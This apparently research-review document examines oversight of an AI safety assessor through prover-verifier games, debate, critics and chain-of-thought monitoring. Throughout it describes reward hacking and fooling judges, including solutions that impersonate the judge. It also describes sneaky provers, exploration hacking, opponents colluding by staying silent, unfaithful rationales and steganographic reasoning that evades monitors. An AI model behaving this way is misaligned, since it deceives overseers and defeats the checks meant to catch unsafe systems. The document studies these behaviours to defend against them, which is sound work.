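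To measure how robust the verifier had become, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to fool it and counted the training steps they needed. The number rose from round to round. When the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing budget, some attacks succeeded until round 4. With a hundredth, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps.

A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily anticipate the mistakes of such a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. Still, the second result suggests that training with a weaker verifier sometimes works better.

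Kirchner and colleagues also showed the helpful prover's solutions to 75 contractors, again with 45 seconds for each. The contractors became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end they could judge the solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had solved far fewer problems. The sneaky prover's solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, but the evidence is a ten-person pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Its participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their results.

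### The cost of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model they had trained only for right answers, a loss they call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. A loss that large would defeat the purpose of the safety scheme, which uses a strong assessor because its verdicts are better than those of a model that people can follow.

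Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested keeping the working as it was and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee tested this in February 2026. They first trained a *solver* only to get right answers, then froze it. A *translator* received the problem and the solver's working and rewrote the working as a step-by-step solution, keeping the solver's answer. The translator earned more reward if the verifier found the solution convincing. A sneaky translator also received the correct answer and tried to write convincing solutions that ended in a wrong one. The rest of the game was much as before.

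On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same base model reached 22.3%, up from 9.6% before training. So the translator removed almost all of the tax, though the comparison may exaggerate how large the tax was. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without space to reason first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score.

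It is less clear that the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee judged legibility from examples and did not test it with human readers. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution calculates 42 and 126 and then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution calculates the same two numbers and gives the answer 126. The faithful translator had learned to write shorter solutions, but not necessarily complete ones, so a verifier can tell which answer is right only by doing the addition itself.

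The models were also small and old (Llama-2-7B as solver and translator, Qwen2-1.5B as verifier). The result shows that separating the two jobs can preserve accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how well a translator would explain a 2026 assessor's reasoning.

### Where would the right answers come from?

Both experiments relied on known answers to decide which solutions to reward. Most safety verdicts have no known answer, but the 1,500 steps that programs can settle do, and so do the steps with planted flaws. The company could train the translator and a verifier on these steps and hope that the training carries over to the 450 steps that only the checker can judge. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar approach where answers are scarce, but they trained on a single set of maths problems and didn't test whether the training carries over.

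Roytburg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked weak models to judge whether another model's reasoning was right, and compared the results with how useful that model's reasoning generally was to weaker models. In maths, the more useful the reasoning, the more often the weak models were right when they flagged an error (a correlation of 0.90 for one of them). On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, the same weak model raised fewer false alarms on more useful reasoning but didn't find more of the errors. In graduate-level science, there was no benefit once the researchers accounted for length. They think this is because a reader can recheck arithmetic on the page but can't work out scientific facts it doesn't know.

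A safety report includes both statistical calculations and claims about how models usually behave after a certain type of training. A clearer explanation might help the checker follow the calculations, but not the claims. For those claims, the company would do better to give the checker the underlying studies.

Some training methods reward clarity without using known answers. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had three other models finish it. The original model earned reward whenever one of them reached the same answer it had, right or wrong. This training alone lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, but a separate round of training on correct answers raised it above its original level.

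Under a reward of this kind, an assessor that wrongly concludes the target is safe still gets the full reward if it leads every other model to the same conclusion. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) avoids this by rewarding a model only if another can finish its reasoning with the *correct* answer, but that again requires known answers for training. The listeners were also about as large as the model they listened to, so the experiment doesn't show that a much weaker checker could follow the result.

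### Rewarding a verdict nobody can confirm

A verdict that a system is unsafe is sometimes easy to confirm, because the assessor can show the system doing something dangerous, but no demonstration can confirm that a system is safe. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied the same imbalance in computer programs, where one failed test proves that a program is buggy but passing any number of tests doesn't prove it correct.

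Models earned rewards for judging whether programs were correct. Answering "correct" earned *b*, and nobody checked that answer. Answering "buggy" earned *r* only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability *p*, then on a buggy program an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, while falsely answering "correct" always earns *b*. A simple prediction is that the model will stay honest if *pr*/*b* is greater than 1.

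The prediction held well in seven settings, which also included logic problems and school maths. No training run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model giving the unchecked answer nearly everywhere. In six of the settings, runs far enough below 1 did end that way. On one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier could still identify the true answer from the model's internal activity, so the training had changed the model's answers without erasing that information.

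Raising *r* far enough to be safe makes the models recognize fewer correct programs. When *pr*/*b* was 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of them.

If an assessor can demonstrate a real danger in only 5% of its attempts, the reward for doing so must be more than 20 times the reward for a verdict of "safe". The company also can't measure this success rate for dangers that nobody has found. All the models in the study had fewer than 4 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger models. But the imbalance comes from the task itself, and a company can avoid it by never rewarding the assessor for a verdict of "safe" and training it only on individual steps that people or programs can confirm or refute.

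### Whether a translation keeps the assessor's reasons

Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, as it did in 99.8% of test cases. By that definition, a translator could replace the solver's argument with a completely different one and still count as faithful. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that legibility concerns whether a reader can verify a solution, however the model arrived at it.

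That is good enough for a proof or a recalculated statistic, but not where the assessor's caveats matter. Suppose the assessor notes that it left out 30 of its 400 test runs because they crashed. Rewarding a translator for convincing the verifier could teach it to drop this note, which would make the text easier to follow but less informative.

The company can test whether the translator preserves the assessor's doubts and errors by inserting some into the text before translation and counting how many remain afterward. Silently repairing an error is as worrying as removing a doubt, because either way the checker reads an argument the assessor never made. The company should also keep the original text so the checker can look up any passage the translation relies on.

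Even a perfect translation passes on only what the assessor wrote, which may differ from what led it to the verdict. Sivakumaran and colleagues found slightly encouraging evidence on this problem. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A" to each question and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. After training to write reasoning that other models could follow, their two models reported using the hint about 4 percentage points more often, on average.

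### Training against the checker

An assessor rewarded for convincing a checker may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues saw this when they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. The prover eventually produced solutions that scored well but were right less than 20% of the time. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool, though.

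In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Three much stronger models that took no part in the training marked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the training marker's newly accepted criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

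| Marker used in training | Subject | Newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak marker, the reward kept rising after real quality had stopped improving. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

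The weak marker made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. Three kinds each made up roughly a third of the mistakes: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, giving credit for something the answer never stated, and accepting a point related to the criterion but different from it. A checker could easily make all three when deciding whether an experiment supports the sentence that cites it, so they would make good categories for planted flaws.

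Even when a stronger marker, GPT-OSS-120B, was used in training, judges without the list of criteria preferred the untrained model, while judges that used the list preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. A checker that marks claims one by one could similarly push an assessor towards a longer report in which more claims pass but the overall case is weaker.

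The most common reply is to keep the final checker out of training. The company would train the translator against one model and use another for the audit. The Kirchner study is evidence that this can work, because its provers became easier for the contractors to judge without ever training on the contractors' judgements. The panel in the Mahmoud study shows that outside judges can catch much of what a training marker misses.

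However, a trick that works on one checker may work on another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on unreliable markers, describes a model that was trained against judges that reason before deciding, and that also learned to fool the separate "gold" judge meant to reveal such tricks. Models from different developers share many mistakes, so keeping the final checker separate reduces the risk by an unknown amount. The separation also weakens if the company retrains the translator every time the final checker objects, because this has much the same effect as using that checker in training.

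Another reply is to train only the translator and never let the checker's judgement affect the assessor, so that the assessor can't learn what the checker approves. Kirchner and colleagues also argue for a translator on the grounds that training a model's working to look good may encourage the model to hide its intentions. The translator still learns to win the checker's approval, but it can be a weaker model that is easier to test, and people can compare its output with the assessor's original.

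The company can also watch for signs of exploitation during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed where researchers plant known biases in a judge and see whether a model learns to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers planted eight such biases, models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing model that had no information about the judge flagged all six affected runs. But those researchers knew which biases to look for when they assessed the auditor, and the company won't know its checker's biases.

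After any such training, the company's earlier detection rate no longer applies, because it was measured on reasons from a model that hadn't been trained to be convincing. The company has to freeze the checker and test it again on flawed steps in the translator's new style. A sneaky translator can write those flaws, including some that people couldn't have devised. The sneaky translator should be a separate model from the translator used in the audit, since Kirchner and colleagues suspect that sharing weights between the two roles made their helpful prover less accurate. It also shouldn't be a copy of the assessor, which could deliberately write flaws that are easy for the checker to catch.

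## Having a second strong model argue against the verdict

A checker that can follow every line still has to find the flaws by itself. For example, if the assessor's report leaves out the tests that went badly, the checker has to think to compare it with the full test log. A second strong model could make that comparison and object that five runs in the log are missing from the report. The checker would then only have to look up those five runs.

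In *debate*, two strong models argue about an answer, and a weaker judge (a person or a model) decides who is right. In *consultancy*, one strong model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. An assessor that gives its reasons to a checker is a consultant. Adding an *opponent*, a second strong model whose job is to find fault with those reasons, turns the check into a debate. The verifier in a prover-verifier game has no opponent to help it.

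### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge. The strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model, the *critic*, said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem and the solution, then ruled the solution correct or incorrect. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

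The researchers scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each kind of verdict ("correct" and "incorrect"), they calculated

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and *R* is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. It penalises a judge that accepts everything. If 75% of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

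| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Wrong solutions the judge rejected (consultancy → debate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.140 | 39% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.140 | 51% → 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.157 | 30% → 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.014 | 58% → 58% |
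| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 | 62% → 57% |

The last column is calculated from the error shares in the paper and is approximate, because the sets of problems differed slightly between formats. The changes in macro-F1 for the bottom two pairs could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the judges caught many more wrong solutions without rejecting more of the correct ones. They still accepted between 22% and 47% of the wrong solutions, far above the 5% miss rate a company might want from its checker.

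Elasky and colleagues think the split arises because a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and only if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judges also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of right verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

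One programming task gives an example of a useful objection. The program had to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes, but it accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs, saw them work and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum total, the judge derived the minimum itself and constructed a small tree that the program got wrong.

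In a task from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study can't show whether either one would be enough alone. The company can test for both with its planted flaws by measuring how many the opponent finds, how many the checker finds alone, and how often the checker accepts a false objection to a sound step.

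Longer debates didn't help, since the judge reached the same verdict from the critic's first statement alone as from a full debate in 94–99% of cases in the three successful pairs. For the Opus pair, the shorter version cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the full debate. Replacing the critic with a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own solution gave no reliable benefit. The critic's benefit therefore doesn't seem to come from extra computing alone.

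### What a critic means for the choice of checker

Elasky and colleagues also repeated the first pair's code judgements with a larger judge, keeping the solutions and arguments the same.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge | Gain from the larger judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The solution alone | 0.661 | 0.801 | 0.140 |
| The solution and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 | 0.113 |
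| The solution and the critic's first statement | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.001 |
| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.004 |

The larger judge did much better than the smaller one when they heard one side or none, but hardly any better when they also heard a critic. The smaller judge with a critic beat the larger judge without one. With a good critic, a company may therefore be able to use a weaker, more trustworthy checker without missing many more flaws.

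The checker can't be arbitrarily weak, though. The 4-billion-parameter judge and gpt-oss-20B gained nothing from a critic, and Engels and colleagues extrapolate that a debate judge would do barely better than chance if the debaters were far stronger. The comparison also covers only one pair of judges, and the larger was the same size as the debaters, so it wasn't a weaker checker.

Part of the critic's benefit came from the judge's instructions, which told the judge to distrust the author's defence and work through its own test. When the researchers removed these instructions, the smaller judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and the benefit of debate fell from 0.140 to 0.073. Removing the instructions made gpt-oss-20B's scores worse in the debate formats and when it saw the solution alone. A company should try several versions of the instructions on its own checker before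 it credits an improvement to the critic.

In the three successful pairs, a judge that read the critic's assessment scored within 0.03 of the critic's own macro-F1. The judge in effect matched the critic's ability and shared its errors, and the Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions. A judge that relies this heavily on a critic needs one that is trying to find flaws.

### Questions the judge can't look up

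Earlier experiments had mixed results, partly because of what the judge could see. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models argue about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debate beat consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judge more accurate. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge that answered alone.

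Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the early gains came from finding evidence, not from better checking. Finding evidence would still be useful in an audit, because the checker may have access to every log but be able to read only a small part of them. An opponent can quote a relevant line that the checker would otherwise miss, and a program can confirm that the line is in the log.

A lone adviser can badly mislead a judge who has no way to check it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. In consultancy, GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. Of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard GPT-4o argue for the wrong one, only 49% still gave the right answer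 at the end. Overall accuracy fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy and rose from 63% to 70% with debate.

AI judges have had less consistent results than those human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 little-known points about science and technology. The accuracy of human judges rose from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which could be chance) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

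The title is a little stronger than the evidence. The people started at 41% and the large models at around 85% or higher, so the models had less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief, so that about half of the judges began with the wrong answer, two of the five large models improved significantly. Still, the results fit the idea that a judge must be able to check the arguments. A judge can trace a program line by line, but for an obscure fact it has little besides its own knowledge and the debaters' word. An opponent will probably help the company's checker most on steps where the checker has the evidence.

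Carro and colleagues also put several judges on the same debate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to discuss the question and reach a consensus were right 44% of the time, compared with 54% for copies that simply voted. Copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer, even when their own was right. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference. If the company runs several copies of its checker on a step, it should count their votes and not let them discuss the step first.

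A less adversarial format may suit very weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The danger for a safety audit is that two strong models working towards agreement may agree on something false.

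### A critic that learns to win

The critics in these experiments had no special training for the role. Training might make a critic better at finding flaws, or better at persuading the checker of flaws that don't exist. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind saw both effects in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote solutions in one role and criticised them in the other. The solver earned *r*, the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured its solution, and the critic earned 1 − *r*.

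Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level as training went on. When the model was trained on the known right answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

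The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a debate without some limit like this will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge.

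They then weakened the judge by no longer giving it space to reason. The critic began to invent quotations and make false claims about the solution, which easily swayed the judge. Accuracy stayed higher when the solution's author could reply to the critic. By contrast, the study that found rebuttals add nothing used critics that hadn't learned to bluff. A company that trains its opponent to win, or that uses a very weak checker, should let the assessor answer each objection.

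### A safety case that relies on debate

At the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

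- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- An agent that plays that well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
- Continued training during deployment keeps that share small.
- The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The argument for the second claim starts from an imaginary debate that covers every argument and every reply, with a judge ruling at the end of each line of argument. Such a debate might be reliable but would be too large to run, so real debaters follow a single line. If both argue well, that line is evidence of how the whole debate would have ended, much as one game of Go is evidence of which player is stronger.

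This holds only under demanding assumptions. People, or a model that simulates them, must judge the small questions at the end of each line of argument without systematic mistakes. The debaters must not hold back strong arguments during training so that those arguments aren't reinforced, a behaviour known as *exploration hacking*. Neither side must be able to win with a false argument that is too hard to refute. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, and they say the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

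The fourth claim limits what a company could use such a case for. If the agent takes 500 actions and 1% of them are bad, about five are bad, and the company is safe if sabotage would take 20. But a single wrong verdict on whether to deploy a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, and retraining afterwards wouldn't undo it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their case fails when a few errors can do great harm. So even a complete case wouldn't justify accepting the assessor's verdict, although it might justify using AI agents for some of the research behind the report.

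### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human judges and debaters. They fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument* and had no remedy for it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, uses prime numbers as an example. A dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range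 that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can work this out, but neither debater can identify the false claim.

The judge has no good rule for this situation. If the judge requires the opponent to name the false claim, the opponent will guess right once in 1,000 tries, so the false argument nearly always wins. If the judge accepts the objection that there is an error somewhere, the opponent can raise it against true arguments too.

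Splitting an argument into smaller pieces doesn't solve the problem, because that is how the dishonest debater created it, but debaters often have to do it anyway. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning short enough for an AI system to judge can become too long to write out when every step must be simple enough for a person to judge. The debaters can then explore only one path through it.

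In a prover-estimator debate, the opponent can challenge a conclusion without locating its flaw. The *prover* breaks its conclusion into subclaims, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true. An estimator that knows one of 1,000 subclaims is false, but not which, can give each of them 99.9%. If the conclusion needs all of them and the judge simply multiplies the probabilities, the result is about 37%, which is too low to accept the conclusion. The prover would gain by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, but it can't tell the false subclaim from the true ones either.

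An honest prover can run into the same difficulty. If the estimator is equally unsure about 1,000 true subclaims, their combined probability also comes out at 37%. The method therefore gives useful answers only for *stable* arguments, where small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues point out that it returns no answer for an unstable argument, which is safe but not useful.

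The estimator may also need more computing than the prover, by up to a factor that grows moderately with the size of the problem, and it is unclear whether developers can build debaters that efficient. The method doesn't catch a prover that uses a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still listed as an open question whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice as the theory predicts.

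The sorted safety report looks unstable in this sense if its verdict depends on all 50 open steps being correct, because small doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the verdict. The company could ask the assessor for several lines of evidence that share no assumptions, so that each would still support the verdict if the others failed. It could also let the opponent estimate the probability of an error without having to locate it. If the opponent's estimates are high for arguments with planted flaws and low for sound ones, a high estimate for a real argument is a good reason to send that argument to the safety team.

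### What the opponent does in the audit

For each of the 450 steps that go to the checker, the opponent reads the step and its evidence and may write one short objection. The objection must point to something specific, such as a log line or a calculation. A program confirms that the line exists. The checker then decides whether the opponent describes the line accurately and whether the step fails because of it.

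Suppose a step reads "The experiment in appendix C shows that the target reports its own mistakes". The opponent replies that in every run of that experiment, the target had instructions to report its mistakes. The checker only has to read the instructions to see whether this is true, which is easier than thinking of the objection.

Some objections will be mistaken. In the three programming pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of all cases. At those rates, 450 steps would produce roughly 14 to 48 mistaken objections. If the checker believed one, the safety team would get a false alarm.

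The opponent can also help with some open steps. Suppose the report claims that forty tests cover the ways the model could do serious harm. The opponent could refute this by naming a way that none of the tests covers, and the checker could confirm that it is missing. If the opponent finds nothing, the claim remains open, because there may be a gap that neither strong model thought of.

An opponent that reads the whole report can also challenge something that many steps rely on. If 140 claims depend on one automatic classifier, one objection backed by transcripts the classifier got wrong could matter more than a hundred objections to separate claims.

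### If both strong models want a favourable verdict

All of this assumes that the opponent tries to find the flaws. But the assessor and the opponent might both prefer that the company deploy the target, for example because they are copies of one model and the target shares their aims. The opponent could then object to unimportant steps and say nothing about the one that matters. Its silence would look the same as that of an honest opponent that had found nothing wrong.

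Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what the other would do. They raise this about an agent that runs many times in succession, but it applies equally to an assessor and an opponent that are copies of the same model.

In the first Qwen pair, the judge rejected 39% of wrong solutions without a critic and 67% with one. If the company measured 67% in its tests and the opponent then did not report a real flaw, the checker's chance of catching it would fall back to about 39%. It might fall further if the opponent reported that it had checked the step and found it sound.

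Opposed rewards make collusion less attractive. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic was rewarded more when the author was rewarded less. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The researchers also tried something close to deliberate collusion, with the weakened judge. They told the author to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge, which meant defending the author whenever it was wrong. Training overrode the author's instructions, and the author's accuracy peaked at about the normal level. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable than with an ordinary critic.

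Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The bad aim was only an instruction, and following it reduced the models' reward, so they learned to ignore it. A model with a lasting aim of its own could argue well throughout training and stay silent in the one audit that affected that aim. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing for this by holding one debater fixed and continuing to train the other against it. If the opponent suddenly starts to win much more often against the same assessor, it may have been holding back. This wouldn't expose an opponent that also holds back during the extra training.

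Using an opponent from a different developer makes coordination harder and should reduce shared blind spots. Several opponents are better than one, since a single honest objection can expose a flaw. If each of three opponents has an independent 20% chance of colluding, the chance that all three collude is 0.8%. If all three descend from the same model, that chance may be close to 20%.

The company can also plant flaws in the report before the opponent reads it and count how many the opponent points out. That catches an opponent that checks carelessly or never objects, but a colluding opponent could point out the planted flaws and leave out the assessor's own. This would be easier for a copy of the assessor, which could guess which step it would have falsified itself.

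To limit the damage a colluding opponent can do, the company can have one copy of the checker judge each step without seeing the opponent's arguments, and have another copy judge any objection. A step passes only if neither copy finds a flaw, and the checker never sees the opponent's endorsements. This produces more false alarms, but the opponent can no longer persuade the checker to accept a step it would have rejected alone.

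## Testing whether the written reasons hide the real ones

Even if neither the checker nor the opponent finds a flaw in any of the 450 steps, the assessor may have reached its verdict in some other way. For example, it may have guessed that the company wanted to deploy the target and then looked for evidence to support deployment. The company therefore also needs evidence about the assessor's real reasons, at least for the 50 open steps and for the choice of which test runs to mention.

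The assessor's real reasons may appear in its *chain of thought*, the text it writes before it answers. This text is closer to rough working than to a finished argument like the report, and may contain a line such as "these five runs look bad, so leave them out". The company can give the checker both the report and the chain of thought, but this helps only if such lines appear in the chain and the checker recognises them.

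### Three ways to lose the real reasons

The assessor may settle on an answer for one reason and then write down another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an example from tests on health questions. The patient's opinion shifted the answers of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, but Astra's chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion.

A model may also reason without writing its reasoning down. It does a lot of computation to produce each word, and it can solve some problems within that computation, much as a person can multiply six by seven in their head. For the same system card, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition maths problems without any written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed half the time on problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, while Astra reached that failure rate on problems that take 30.9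 minutes. Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

Finally, the chain of thought may contain *encoded reasoning* (or steganographic reasoning), reasoning carried in text that appears to mean something else. Models can learn to do this from instructions or through training. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) warn against judging text by its appearance, because encoded text can look entirely normal and strange text can be a harmless by-product of training.

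A more capable reader might decode a hidden message or see through an after-the-fact excuse, but no reader can find reasoning that the assessor didn't write down.

### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

A chain of thought is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and *monitorable* to the degree that a reader can use it to predict or detect the behaviour of interest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes the two. For monitoring to work, the paper requires the incriminating reasoning to appear in the chain, in a form the reader can follow, whenever a model carries out a harmful action that needs reasoning. The chain could misdescribe much else without defeating the monitor.

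*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which evidence for one of these properties didn't establish the other. In the first, three open models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and the reference answer. They assigned the right label to 42% of the analyses by the smallest model, DeepSeek-14B, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across all three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

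In one case, the model claimed that certain characters in the input would make a program write past the end of its memory. The explanation was coherent but technically wrong, and the jury accepted it unanimously. A stricter marking scheme didn't fix the problem, because the jury then labelled almost nothing as correct. A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15.

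The jury could have failed in this way even if every chain had been faithful. To look for signs that the chains were faithful, Li and colleagues also removed the part of the model's internal activity that tracked whether it had identified a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random parts, which weakly suggests that the chains were faithful. The jury's failure is the firmer result. It is a bad sign for the audit because at least one juror, GPT-5.4, was far more capable than the models it judged, while the company's checker will be less capable than the assessor.

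In the second experiment, the questions came with a false hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose the hinted option on 112 of 398 questions. GPT-5.4 then read 22 chains of thought, half from cases where the hint had changed the answer, and correctly identified which ones those were. However, a rule that looked only at the final answers would have done equally well. Most chains (73%) mentioned the hint, but they may not have described its effect accurately. Seven attempts to locate that effect inside the model failed, so it remains unknown whether the chains were faithful.

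For the audit, the company can deliberately try to influence the assessor's verdict. It gives the assessor the same evidence about a practice system twice, once with a note saying that management hopes to deploy the system this week and once without. If the verdict changes, people can look for the note's influence in the chain of thought and the report, and see whether the checker notices it. This measures monitorability for that kind of influence.

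### Why a weaker reader is more exposed

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare a real reader with an ideal one that knows exactly how a model's chains lead to its outputs and how to judge those outputs. They split the real reader's shortfall into two parts. The *information gap* measures how badly the reader predicts what the model will do after writing a given chain. The *elicitation error* measures how badly the reader would judge the output even if it knew what the output was. If *ε* measures how far the reader's judgements differ from the ideal reader's, then

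*ε* ≤ information gap + elicitation error

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2*ε*)

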